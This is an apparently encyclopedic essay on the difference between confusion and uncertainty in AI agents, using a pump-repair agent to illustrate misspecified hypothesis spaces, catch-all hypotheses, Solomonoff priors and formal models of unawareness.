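# Confusion as distinct from uncertainty in AI agents

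## What separates being confused from being unsure

An agent, human or artificial, is uncertain when it has a list of possible answers to a question and does not know which is true. It expresses this uncertainty by giving each answer a probability. An agent is confused when none of its hypotheses or concepts is adequate to the question, whether or not it notices. For example, the right answer may be missing from its list, or the list may rest on a category that matches nothing in the world. Statisticians, economists, philosophers and AI researchers have all written about confusion, mostly under other names, but they disagree about whether it is a separate state or only uncertainty over a longer list of answers than the agent considered.

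Suppose a repair agent has to find out why a pump keeps shutting down. It has three hypotheses (a worn bearing, a blocked filter, a failing motor winding) and no reason to favour any of them, so it gives each a probability of 1/3. The true cause is a dip in the building's voltage whenever the lift starts, which is not among the three. The agent now takes readings of vibration, pressure and temperature. If one of its hypotheses were true, the readings would typically have a probability of about 1 in 100 under that hypothesis. The actual readings have a probability of 1 in a million if the bearing is worn, and 1 in 100 million under either of the other hypotheses.

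These numbers have standard names, which Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, sets out. The probability of a hypothesis before the evidence, P(H), is its prior. The probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, P(E | H), is its likelihood. The probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, P(H | E), is its posterior. Bayes' rule connects them:

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E \mid H_j)}$$

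For the repair agent the calculation runs as follows.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 1/3 | 10⁻⁶ | 3.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 98% |
| Blocked filter | 1/3 | 10⁻⁸ | 3.33 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| Failing winding | 1/3 | 10⁻⁸ | 3.33 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
| Total | 1 | | 3.40 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% |

The agent is 98% sure that the bearing is worn and replaces it, but the pump shuts down again. The trouble comes from dividing by the total, which makes the posteriors add up to 1 but also cancels any factor the likelihoods share. If the likelihoods had been 10⁻², 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁴, as expected from a pump with a worn bearing, the posteriors would still have been 98%, 1% and 1%. The total would have been ten thousand times larger, and that difference is the only sign of the problem. An agent that keeps only its posteriors discards the total.

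(A tiny likelihood proves nothing alone. Any particular sequence of 100 tosses of a fair coin has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the fair-coin hypothesis implies as much in advance. What counts is a result far less probable than the hypothesis led one to expect, which Arbital's *Strictly confused*, an entry in an online encyclopedia, calls strict confusion. Hence the "1 in 100" above.)

More evidence of the same kind makes the problem worse. If a second, independent set of readings has the same three likelihoods, the posterior for the bearing rises from 98% to 99.98%, even though every hypothesis has now failed to fit both sets of readings.

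An agent about to roll a die that it knows to be fair is unsure but not confused. It gives each face a probability of 1/6, so it is as unsure as anyone can be about six outcomes, but its picture of the die is right and no extra hypothesis would help it. The source of the uncertainty matters little here. The forum post *Two Types of (Human) Uncertainty* contrasts a coin that one believes to be fair with a coin about which one has two rival hypotheses, one predicting heads and the other tails. Both states give heads a 50% chance on the next toss. They differ over two tosses, because a fair coin gives each of the four sequences a 25% chance, while a coin that always lands the same way up can only give two heads or two tails. In either state, the agent's hypotheses can include the true one, and tossing the coin will help to find it.

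An agent's confidence and the adequacy of its hypotheses can therefore vary independently. An agent can be unsure with adequate hypotheses, like the die roller, or confident with bad ones, like the repair agent. The repair agent would be both unsure and confused if the likelihood of the worn bearing were also lowered to 10⁻⁸, because its posterior would then be 1/3 for each cause, the same as its prior.

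Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that the designers of AI agents mostly overlook this distinction. They say agents treat ignorance as uncertainty about variables they already represent, so low uncertainty shows only that an agent is confident within its frame of the task, which may be incomplete. They sorted the literature on systems that take the initiative into six families, from recommenders to tool-using language-model agents. They found even partial support for discovering missing dimensions of a task in only one family, the systems that work out a user's needs through clarifying dialogue. The position paper classifies systems by what their designs provide for and does not test how agents behave when their frame is wrong.

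### Hypothesis spaces that leave out the truth

An agent's hypothesis space is the set of possibilities to which it can assign probability. The space is realizable if it contains the truth with non-zero probability, and misspecified otherwise. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe realizability as a common assumption in Bayesian theory and ask what remains without it.

A Bayesian agent still has the guarantee that the probability it gives to the data is never lower than the prior of any hypothesis multiplied by the probability that hypothesis gives to the data. So the agent can never predict much worse than its best hypothesis. The repair agent's total of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷, for example, is a little over a third of the 10⁻⁶ that the worn-bearing hypothesis gave to the data. This is of no use to the pump's owner, because the best hypothesis is itself a bad explanation. Beyond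 prediction, the agent has fewer guarantees. Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong: the posterior may oscillate forever, probabilities may be uncalibrated, estimates of averages and hidden quantities may be bad, and the agent may fail at a repair agent's whole job, identifying the causal structure.

The statisticians Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give the general form of what happened to the repair agent. Under fairly mild conditions, after *n* observations the posterior of a hypothesis θ is approximately

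$$p(\theta \mid y_1, \dots, y_n) \approx p(\theta)\, \exp\{-n\,(d(\theta) - d^*)\}$$

Here *d*(θ) measures how far the predictions of θ diverge, per observation, from the real source of the data, and *d*\* is the smallest divergence that any hypothesis in the space achieves. The posterior depends only on the difference between the two, so it would not change if every hypothesis were worse by the same amount. Updating therefore moves the agent toward the best approximation it has, but the posterior does not show how good that approximation is. Gelman and Shalizi describe the Bayesian agent as certain that some hypothesis in its space is exactly true. They add that working Bayesian statisticians do not believe this about their models.

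Misspecification is not the same as confusion. Gelman and Shalizi point out that all the models used in social science are false, yet people learn from them. Suppose an agent assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and that its tosses are independent, but the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, so the agent's hypothesis space is misspecified. The agent will settle on a bias of 1/2, which is good enough for guessing the number of heads in the next thousand tosses but useless for guessing the next one. If the coin instead lands in runs that double in length (one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on), the share of heads keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and the agent leans furthest toward heads just as a long run of tails begins. Whether a false model leaves its user confused depends on the question, which is why the definition of confusion above refers to "the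 matter at hand".

Even an enormous hypothesis space can leave out the true environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, has about as large a space as anyone has proposed. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, but AIXI itself does not belong to that class. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the world contains a second agent running AIXI, the true environment lies outside the first agent's space, so theorems that assume realizability no longer apply to the first agent. This case is exotic, but Demski and Garrabrant make a more general point about AIXI, that the theory gets its results by making the agent far bigger than its environment. A real agent is part of the world and smaller than it, so it cannot represent every way the world might be.

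### Five conditions that go by the name of confusion

The repair agent could have gone wrong in several ways, and writers on the subject do not always say which they mean.

The repair agent may never have thought of the voltage dip. This is unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information". Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, give the example of Iceland's first hydropower plant, built in 1904. Some people thought imported coal was a viable alternative, but nobody weighing the options considered the effect on the climate, even as an improbable one. For Steele and Stefánsson, an agent is aware of a possibility only if it could factor it into the decision as things stand, without more evidence or reflection, so absent-mindedness also counts as limited awareness. By that test, a repair agent with a manual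 on voltage dips in its memory is still unaware of them if nothing prompts it to apply the manual to the pump.

Or the agent may have "some electrical trouble" on its list and nothing more specific, which is coarse awareness. That entry is true, so the hypothesis space contains the truth and is formally realizable. The space is still inadequate because the agent cannot say how probable the readings are under that hypothesis without knowing which electrical trouble it is.

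A hypothesis space can also exclude the truth even when people can imagine it. An agent's engineers may know about voltage dips but give it a model that covers only mechanical faults, perhaps because that model was easier to compute. Similarly, anyone can imagine the coin that alternates, but the assumption of independent tosses rules it out. AIXI's hypotheses also leave out a world that its theorists can describe.

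An agent may instead have a full list of hypotheses, including the voltage dip, but no grounds for giving the dip a prior of 1/4 rather than 1/20. Schipper calls this ambiguity, in a scheme that extends a distinction by the economist Frank Knight. Under risk, the agent conceives of all the relevant possibilities and can give them probabilities. Under ambiguity, it conceives of them all but has difficulty giving them probabilities. Under unawareness, it cannot conceive of them all. Ambiguity, also known as Knightian uncertainty, is not confusion as defined here, because the hypotheses may all be sound. But the two often occur together, because a poor grasp of the possibilities is a common reason for lacking firm probabilities.

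Finally, the agent's concepts may fail to refer. MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, discusses an example by the philosopher Joseph Camp, in which a man named Fred keeps an ant colony, mistakes two big ants for one, and calls it "Charley". Since "Charley" has no unique referent, Camp holds that Fred's claims about Charley are neither true nor false, and MacFarlane is inclined to agree. But Camp thinks that calling Fred confused is a verdict on how others should appraise his reasoning, while MacFarlane thinks it describes Fred's psychology, in which one mental file takes in information from two sources. If MacFarlane is right, one could in principle look for this sort of confusion inside an agent.

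The repair agent can become confused in the same way if two pumps send their readings down one channel. "The pump has a worn bearing" then has the same problem as "Charley is hungry". Considering more hypotheses about "the pump" will not help, and it is hard to see what claim a 98% probability would apply to.

### Being confused and noticing it

Fred does not know that he is confused, and the repair agent, at 98%, has no obvious reason to look further. Such an agent's knowledge of its own condition would be limited in any case. Schipper observes that one may know in general that there are things one has not thought of, but cannot know that one is unaware of a specific event, because singling out the event means thinking of it.

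*Unintended Consequences* (2026) models agents that learn the causal structure of their surroundings by acting on them. Such an agent may have abandoned its beliefs several times after surprising observations without ever considering that its present beliefs might be misspecified too. The paper has to add this awareness separately, by giving each action a weight for the chance of learning something unforeseeable and assigning a value to learning it, without specifying what it is.

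An agent can notice that all its hypotheses are inadequate without having a better one. Gelman and Shalizi recall that by the beginning of the 20th century, physicists knew of several anomalies, including the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect. Physicists knew they were confused, because Newtonian physics clearly had to be wrong somewhere, but nobody yet had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. An agent can also conclude that its hypotheses are all inadequate when one of them is correct. A worn bearing will occasionally produce very odd readings, and an agent that had considered wear but then rejects all its hypotheses has raised a false alarm.

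### Where the four views part

Orthodox Bayesians hold that confusion is ordinary uncertainty over a larger space of possibilities, so the repair agent should add a catch-all hypothesis, "something other than these three", and give it a probability like any other. Theorists of unawareness reply that an agent cannot weigh what it has not conceived of, and that probabilities over the possibilities it has conceived of do not represent this unawareness. Defenders of imprecise probability give up the single number and, as Mahtani describes in *Imprecise Probabilities*, represent a belief state as a set of probability functions, which yields a lowest and a highest probability for each proposition. The argument from ontological crises concerns the concepts in which an agent states its goals. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent whose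 goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as a movement of atoms, but then adopts a quantum physics in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the distinction ever changes a decision. If an agent with a well-chosen catch-all hypothesis would always act the same way as an agent with a separate notion of confusion, the orthodox view loses little by leaving that notion out. If they would sometimes act differently, it matters whether an agent can recognize on its own that all its hypotheses fail, and whether current AI agents do. It also matters what such an agent could report to the people who rely on it, given that "98% worn bearing" correctly states the repair agent's posterior.

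## The view that confusion is ordinary uncertainty

Orthodox Bayesians hold that an ideal agent's hypothesis space covers every way the world could be, so it always includes the truth. On this view, apparent confusion is probability on hypotheses the agent has not yet spelled out. An agent that suspects all its theories are wrong assigns them a low total probability and the rest to the remaining possibilities, then updates both by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

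The philosopher Chloé de Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth* (2024), defines orthodoxy as the view that an agent's degrees of belief should obey the probability calculus and that the agent should update them by Bayes' rule. Orthodoxy also interprets a probability of 1 as absolute certainty and the whole hypothesis space as a necessary truth, so the space cannot be just a list of the possibilities the agent has thought of.

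By this standard the repair agent made a mistake before it took any readings. It gave each of its three causes a probability of 1/3, and so gave a probability of 1 to the claim that the cause was one of them, although no necessary truth limits pumps to three faults. De Canson explains the problem with such a list in *On Algebra Relativisation*. Under standard decision theory, an agent should stake anything, even its life, on a claim to which it gives a probability of 1. Someone who can name only two film genres, comedies and thrillers, would then have to bet their life that the next film is one or the other. This is absurd, because being unable to name a third genre is different from thinking that there cannot be one. (If the person does think a third genre impossible, de Canson accepts that the bet is rational from their own perspective.) So unless the repair agent believes no other fault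 is possible, it needs a fourth entry.

### The catch-all hypothesis and the case against it

That entry is the catch-all hypothesis, "something other than these three". Statisticians were arguing about it by 1962, in a discussion published that year and reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015). George Barnard objected that probabilities add up to 1 only over a complete list, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain some data. Leonard Savage, a leading Bayesian, replied that adding "something else" always completes the list. He conceded that the probability of the data given "something else" would be vague, but thought the prior probability of "something else" was usually very small. Barnard then asked for the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else". Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, and "something else" doesn't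 specify one.

Another Bayesian, Dennis Lindley, proposed to set aside some probability ε for everything unlisted and to treat every posterior as conditional on the truth being on the list. If somebody proposed a brilliant new hypothesis, Lindley would add it to the list. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to 1, and that two probabilities of 1/3 are not comparable if they are conditional on different lists. The statistician Egon Pearson added that Bayesians know at the start that their probabilities are conditional, but "when you come to the answer you forget about it". The repair agent did the same, since its 98% was correct on the condition that the cause was on the list, and the agent replaced the bearing as if that condition held.

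Supporters of the catch-all have disagreed about how probable it is. In *Vindication*, Shimony describes a "tempering condition": any seriously proposed hypothesis should get a prior high enough to give it a chance of eventual acceptance. The philosopher Wesley Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), reports that Shimony also wanted a fairly high prior for the catch-all, in contrast to Savage's "very small", because experience shows that science is difficult and that the right theory has often been one nobody had yet conceived. However, according to Wenmackers and Romeijn's *New Theory about Old Evidence* (2016), Shimony suggested giving the catch-all no numerical prior.

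Critics conclude that nothing could settle the probability of the catch-all hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Bradley asks on what basis anyone could choose a probability for prospects they know nothing about. Wenmackers and Romeijn say that scientists set a hypothesis's prior by comparing the theory behind it with other theories, and that the catch-all has no theory behind it. John Earman worried instead that if each new theory takes its prior from the catch-all's share, later theories have to start with smaller and smaller probabilities.

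Salmon thought the likelihood was the harder problem. The catch-all covers all the hypotheses that nobody takes seriously or has thought of. Some of them would make the evidence certain, but the probability of the evidence given the whole catch-all depends on how much weight those hypotheses have within it. Salmon argued that estimating this likelihood would require guessing the future history of science. He thought the past success rate of similar hypotheses could supply rough values for priors, though.

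Wenmackers and Romeijn show where the two unknown numbers enter. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability functions over the possible evidence, and the catch-all as every such function that no explicit hypothesis includes. Let τ be the catch-all's prior, *x*(E) its likelihood, and *p*ᵢ the prior that hypothesis *i* would have if the explicit hypotheses were the only ones. Then

$$P(H_i \mid E) = \frac{(1-\tau)\,p_i\,P(E \mid H_i)}{(1-\tau)\sum_j p_j\,P(E \mid H_j) + \tau\,x(E)}$$

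Without values for τ and *x*(E), an agent cannot calculate any posterior. It can still calculate the ratio of two posteriors, because they share a denominator, and Salmon recommends that scientists choose between theories by such ratios. But the repair agent's ratios, like its posteriors, would have been the same if the readings had been normal for a worn bearing. An agent that uses only ratios therefore avoids the problem of the catch-all, but it cannot learn that its whole list is bad. Salmon acknowledges that his method compares theories without evaluating any of them individually.

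### A defence of the catch-all

De Canson argues that the critics are wrong about catch-alls. In her main example, someone receives a wrapped book and wonders whether it is a novel or a collection of poems. They have never heard of short stories. Their awareness could grow in three ways:

- **Orthogonal growth:** they realize that the book could be a hardback or a paperback. This cuts across the old possibilities and gives four new ones (hardback novel, paperback novel, and the same for poems).
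- **Internal growth:** they realize that poems can be in verse or in prose, which divides one old possibility in two.
- **Lateral growth:** they realize that the book could be a collection of short stories, which is incompatible with both old possibilities.

Philosophers generally agree that the first two kinds consist in splitting possibilities that the agent already had. Lateral growth looks different. If the space never expands, short stories must have been in it all along, and the only place for them is a catch-all, "neither a novel nor poems". Critics therefore say that orthodoxy can only describe lateral growth with the help of a defective proposition. De Canson reconstructs their charge as follows:

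1. Catch-all propositions are unintelligible.
2. Unintelligible propositions are intractable, meaning that there is no principled way to give them a probability.
3. We should reject any project that relies on intractable propositions.

She thinks premise 2 is the crux, and that it is false. If the recipient knows that the friend who gave them the book loves experimental literature, they can be fairly confident that it is nothing as ordinary as a novel or a poetry collection, without any idea what else it might be. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect the present ones to fail too, and so give a high probability to "some theory nobody has formulated". In both cases the agent does not know what the proposition amounts to, but knows enough about it to assign a reasonable probability. Conversely, the recipient knows exactly what novels and poems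 are, but may have no idea which this friend would choose.

De Canson doubts that anyone can say what "unintelligible" means in premise 1. It cannot mean that the agent is unable to list all the instances, since nobody can list all novels. It also cannot mean that the agent would fail to recognize an instance, since anyone who can recognize novels and poems can recognize a book that is neither. And a layperson told that the candidates in fundamental physics are supersymmetry, quantum gravity and "something else" may understand none of the three, though only the last is a catch-all.

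Premise 3's ban on intractable propositions would exclude far more than catch-alls, because many ordinary propositions are also hard to assess, to different degrees. De Canson allows that such cases might be a reason to represent beliefs by sets of probabilities, but that reason would apply to ordinary hypotheses as well.

A critic could make the weaker claim that catch-alls are usually harder to assess than other propositions. De Canson replies that a tendency cannot support a general objection to orthodoxy. This seems right as a defense of orthodoxy's coherence, but it is less helpful to someone building a repair agent who needs to decide what probability to assign to a catch-all.

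Her examples also help more with the prior than with the likelihood. Suppose the recipient weighs the parcel and finds it is 180 grams. They have some idea how often novels weigh that little, but it is harder to estimate how often books that are neither novels nor poems do. Knowing that the friend likes experimental writing does not help much, because the estimate depends on what those other books are.

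De Canson also argues, independently of the examples, that orthodoxy needs catch-alls whether or not the agent ever thinks of anything new. Anyone who can entertain "it will rain" can entertain "it will not rain", and the probability calculus requires an agent that has a probability for one to have a probability for the other. By the same rule, an agent that entertains "a novel or poems" must also entertain its negation, "neither", which is the catch-all. The mathematics represents only logical relations between propositions and cannot distinguish catch-alls from other propositions.

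This leads to what she calls the refinement view, on which all awareness growth consists in splitting old possibilities into finer ones. When the recipient learns about short stories, "neither a novel nor poems" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", just as "poems" splits into verse and prose. The agent can now tell more possibilities apart, but the space as a whole has not grown. De Canson admits that the view does not fit one kind of case, where an agent is convinced that novels and poems are the only books there could be. She treats this as an instance of the older problem that orthodoxy requires agents to recognize every necessary truth, which no real agent does.

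The refinement view describes the result of thinking of a new hypothesis, but not how an agent comes to think of it. Updating on the pump's readings can move probability into the catch-all, but it cannot split the catch-all into "voltage dip" and "something else still". *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) argues more generally that updating is not enough to acquire new representations, but allows that a larger Bayesian system could construct them by other means. An orthodox agent needs such a system. How the agent's probabilities should change once the system has produced a new hypothesis is a separate question.

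### The repair agent with a catch-all

Suppose the repair agent gives the catch-all a prior of 5% and divides the other 95% equally among its three causes. The readings have the same likelihoods as before under those causes. The agent has to assume a likelihood for the readings under the catch-all, and the table compares two assumptions.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Posterior if the catch-all's likelihood is 10⁻⁴ | Posterior if it is 10⁻⁷ |
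|---|---|---|---|
| Worn bearing | 31.7% | 5.9% | 96.5% |
| Blocked filter | 31.7% | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| Failing winding | 31.7% | 0.06% | 1.0% |
| Something else | 5% | 93.9% | 1.5% |

With 10⁻⁴, the agent correctly concludes that the cause is probably not on its list. With 10⁻⁷, it replaces the bearing again. The prior matters much less. Changing it to 1% or 20% would move the 94% to 75% or 99%, and the 1.5% to 0.3% or 7%, so neither change would affect which repair the agent makes. Orthodoxy can therefore represent the repair agent's confusion, but whether the agent *concludes* that it is confused depends on a number it has no obvious source for.

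The catch-all's likelihood can depend on how many causes it contains, and an agent that has not thought of those causes cannot count them. Suppose the catch-all consists of *n* equally probable causes, one of which gives the readings the usual probability of 1 in 100, while the others practically rule them out. Its likelihood is then 1/(100*n*), which is 10⁻⁴ for 100 unlisted causes and 10⁻⁷ for 100,000.

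Even with 100,000 possible causes, an ideal agent would have a separate hypothesis for each, so after the first readings it would assign nearly all the probability of "something else" to the one cause that fits. A second, independent set of readings would have a probability of 1 in 100 under that cause, and would raise the total probability of causes outside the original three from 1.5% to over 99%. The repair agent cannot distinguish the causes within its catch-all. If it again assumes a probability of 10⁻⁷ for the second set, the catch-all's probability falls to about 0.2%. The orthodox account of confusion therefore works for an agent that has the missing hypotheses in some form, but may fail badly for one that has only a label for them.

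De Canson could answer that orthodoxy requires an agent's probabilities only to be coherent, not to be good. The two columns of the table would then belong to two agents with different opinions, neither of them irrational. This is true, but accepting it as the answer means giving up on finding the right number. She could also say that the problem is not special to catch-alls, since an agent facing an unfamiliar model of pump may be just as unsure how a worn bearing would affect the readings.

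The most useful answer, I would expect her critics to agree, is that the agent may know something about unlisted causes as a class.

Suppose the agent's repair records show that 5% of faults had causes outside the usual three. Suppose they also show that 40% of those faults produced readings that fitted none of the usual causes, compared with 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary faults. If the agent describes its evidence simply as "readings that fit nothing on the list", the posterior probability of the catch-all is about 95%. The agent needs no idea of what the other causes are, just as de Canson says of the book. But it does need a record of comparable cases, which an agent in a new setting will not have.

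Records can also supply the prior. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, studies an agent that cannot form beliefs about particular objects it has never conceived of, but can form beliefs about whether the next object will be new. If the agent has sampled *T* objects and found *K* different kinds, one such rule gives

$$P(\text{next object is new}) = \frac{\alpha K + \theta}{T + \theta}$$

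where θ reflects how strongly the agent expected novelty at the outset and α how much each past novelty makes it expect another. Take a repair agent that has fixed 49 pumps and met only three causes. With α = 1/2 and θ = 1, the probability of a new cause is 2.5/50, or 5%. With α = 0 and θ = 1, a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838, it is 2%. The rule assumes that the order in which old and new causes turn up does not matter, and the two parameters are the agent's own opinions, which Schipper shows how to derive from its choices. This goes some way to answering the complaint that a catch-all's prior must be arbitrary. It does not say how probable a given vibration reading is if the cause is new.

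### The widest hypothesis space on offer

One way to get likelihoods for everything is to put every hypothesis on the list from the start. Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, proposed a prior that does this for all computable hypotheses, meaning those whose predictions a computer program can calculate. In the form that *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses, the prior of a hypothesis H is

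$$P(H) = 2^{-K(H)}$$

where *K*(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes H. Each additional bit halves the prior, so simple hypotheses get more probability than complicated ones. When somebody thinks of a "new" hypothesis, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends giving it this prior and then updating on all the old evidence, as if the hypothesis had been there from the beginning.

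In the pump example, suppose that the shortest program for the voltage dip is 10 bits longer than the one for the worn bearing. The voltage dip's prior is then about 1,000 times lower. If it gives the readings the usual probability of 1 in 100, its likelihood is 10,000 times higher, so its posterior probability is about 10 times higher. The prior also penalizes a hypothesis that simply has the readings written into it. Such a hypothesis gives the readings a probability of 1, a million times higher than the worn bearing does. But if writing them in takes 30 more bits, its prior is about a billion times lower, so its posterior probability is about 1,000 times lower.

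In a computable world, an agent with this prior can be surprised and can initially give the truth a very low probability, but its hypotheses always include the true one. This is the clearest version of the orthodox claim that confusion is only uncertainty over a larger space of hypotheses.

No real agent can use the prior as it stands, because no general procedure can calculate *K*(H), and an agent cannot work with a hypothesis that takes more memory or computing time than it has. The limit on memory and time is most severe when the agent is part of the world it is modeling, since an exact model of that world would have to include the agent, with the model inside it, as well as everything else. So an agent that considers only hypotheses it can compute exactly is in effect wrongly certain that the world is simpler than itself.

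The limit on complexity undermines any guarantee that a real agent's hypothesis space contains the whole truth, but it does not explain confusion like the repair agent's. The voltage dip is a simple hypothesis that the agent could easily have held in memory, but nothing brought it to mind.

### What a limited Bayesian can still do

Orthodox Bayesians can accept all this and still deny that confusion requires a new kind of uncertainty. On their view, an agent with limited memory and imagination should expect to be missing hypotheses, and can allow for that with ordinary probabilities. It can give a substantial probability to "something I haven't thought of" and highly value actions that might reveal missing hypotheses, such as reading the manual or asking an electrician. It can also estimate how a typical surprise would affect its answer to the question at hand.

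Suppose the owner wants to know whether the pump will be running by Friday. All three listed causes are quick to repair, so the chance is 90% if one of them is right. A cautious agent assigns a 20% probability to unlisted causes and guesses that the chance is 30% if one of those is right. Its answer is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%.

Sometimes an agent has no idea whether surprises would raise or lower its probability. It can then keep its current probability while expecting that number to change a lot. For example, an agent at 50% today can expect to be at either 10% or 90% next week, with equal chances, because the average is still 50%. Such an agent has reason to put off decisions that can wait. When a decision cannot wait, an agent that maximizes expected utility has to settle on a number, even if it is uncomfortable with the precision.

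The answer about Friday depends only slightly on the guesses behind it. If the chance of a quick repair with an unlisted cause were anywhere from 10% to 50%, the total would range only from 74% to 82%. To find the fault, however, the agent has to decide how far odd readings should raise the 20% probability of an unlisted cause, and that again requires the catch-all's likelihood.

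## The view that unawareness is a separate state

An agent that gives a voltage dip a probability of zero believes there isn't one and would bet accordingly. The repair agent with its three causes has no belief about voltage dips because it has never considered them. Economists and logicians who study unawareness hold that these are different states and that no probability, not even zero, represents unawareness.

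Proponents of this view usually distinguish unawareness from uncertainty by what the agent knows about its own ignorance. Someone who is unsure whether it will rain does not know that it will, and knows that they do not know. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, give the example of a person having a house built who does not foresee that city regulations will rule out the planned driveway. This person does not know about the regulations, but it would be absurd to say that they know they do not know. Modica and Rustichini had defined unawareness in 1994 as not knowing a fact and not knowing that one does not know it.

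The difference can also show up in choices. In *Preference-Based Unawareness*, Schipper (2011) calls an event null if its payoffs make no difference to what the agent prefers. Suppose a service contract for the pump may include a clause that pays $100 if the voltage dips, or one that pays $100 if it does not. An agent that gives voltage dips a probability of zero pays nothing extra for the first clause and up to $100 for the second. An unaware agent, to whom neither clause means anything, pays nothing extra for either. Schipper proves that being unaware of an event is equivalent, in behaviour, to treating both the event and its negation as null. No probability of a voltage dip fits such prices, because the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1. The test is difficult to run in practice because explaining the clauses to the agent makes it aware of voltage dips.

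### A logic with two kinds of knowledge

The computer scientists Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published the first formal treatment in 1988. Halpern and Rêgo (2009), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited*, summarize it. In the usual logic of knowledge, an agent considers a certain set of worlds possible and knows whatever is true in all of them. Fagin and Halpern add a list of the sentences the agent is aware of, which gives three operators:

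- K φ, implicit knowledge: φ is true in every world the agent considers possible.
- A φ, awareness: φ is on the agent's list.
- X φ, explicit knowledge: both of these hold, so X φ is equivalent to K φ ∧ A φ.

Dropping the requirement that whatever an agent knows is true turns the same definitions into definitions of implicit and explicit belief. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) describes awareness as the ability to refer to or entertain a proposition, regardless of whether one believes it. Explicit knowledge is what the agent can currently use to reason and make decisions.

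Suppose the repair agent's logs record when the pump stopped and when the lift started, and the times always match. "The pump has stopped only when the lift started" is then true in every world the agent considers possible, so the agent knows it implicitly. But if the agent has never thought about the lift, the sentence is not on its list, and the agent cannot use it. Modelers usually also assume that an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic proposition in it. The sentence "I do not know that the pump has stopped only when the lift started" also mentions the lift, so the agent cannot know that explicitly either. By the same reasoning, no agent can explicitly know of any specific fact that it is unaware of that fact.

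The logic shows what follows from a given list but does not explain why the lift is missing from it. In every world in the model, it is still either true or false that the lift stops the pump. An orthodox Bayesian could therefore accept the logic as an account of which parts of a complete hypothesis space an agent can currently use.

### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Economists often work with states instead of sentences. A standard state-space model has a set Ω of states, each a complete description of a way the world might be. An event is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows the event E, U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ denotes the complement. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model can represent unawareness under three conditions.

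| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)) | An agent unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E. |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | An agent never knows that it is unaware of E in particular. |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | An agent unaware of E is unaware of being unaware of E. |

They then add a common assumption about knowledge, necessitation: K(Ω) = Ω, meaning that the agent always knows every tautology. It follows that the agent is never unaware of anything:

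$$\begin{aligned} U(E) &\subseteq U(U(E)) && \text{by AU introspection} \\ &\subseteq \neg K(\neg K(U(E))) && \text{by plausibility, applied to } U(E) \\ &= \neg K(\Omega) && \text{by KU introspection} \\ &= \emptyset && \text{by necessitation} \end{aligned}$$

By KU introspection, the third line, "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the voltage dip" is true in every state. In a model where events are sets of states, it is therefore the same event as any tautology, such as "the pump is running or it is not". The first two lines imply that an unaware agent does not know this event, but an agent that knows all tautologies must know it.

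Dropping necessitation does not solve the problem. Dekel and colleagues show that even if the agent only satisfies monotonicity, meaning that if E implies F, an agent that knows E also knows F, an agent unaware of even one thing knows nothing at all. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) adds that the theorems are much more general than the state-space models in which Dekel and colleagues phrased them.

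Dekel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a variation on a Sherlock Holmes story. A dog would have barked at a human intruder, and a cat would have howled at an intruding dog. Neither made a sound, so Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks that a human, a dog or nobody could have come. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and does not know that he does not know, so he seems unaware of that possibility. But he is unaware of it only in the state with no intruder. His unawareness is therefore the same event as "there was no intruder", and Watson is aware of that event, since he knows that he does not know it to be true. In the model, he is therefore aware of his own unawareness of a human intruder, which AU introspection forbids.

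### What the theorem shows about the Bayesian picture

The theorem does not involve probabilities, and it does not refute orthodox Bayesianism. Orthodox Bayesians already require an ideal agent to recognize every necessary truth, so they can accept that such an agent is unaware of nothing. But they cannot then use the same model to represent the repair agent when it had not thought of the voltage at all. Svetlova and van Elst (2014) similarly argue in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics* that a prior represents ignorance of which event on a given list will occur, whereas a real surprise is possible only if the list is incomplete.

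Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the assumptions that every proposition is either true or false in every state, and that whether an agent knows a proposition depends only on the set of states in which it is true. They suggest giving up the first assumption, because the states in a standard model serve as both the modeler's and the agent's descriptions of the world, and the agent's descriptions should leave out whatever it is unaware of.

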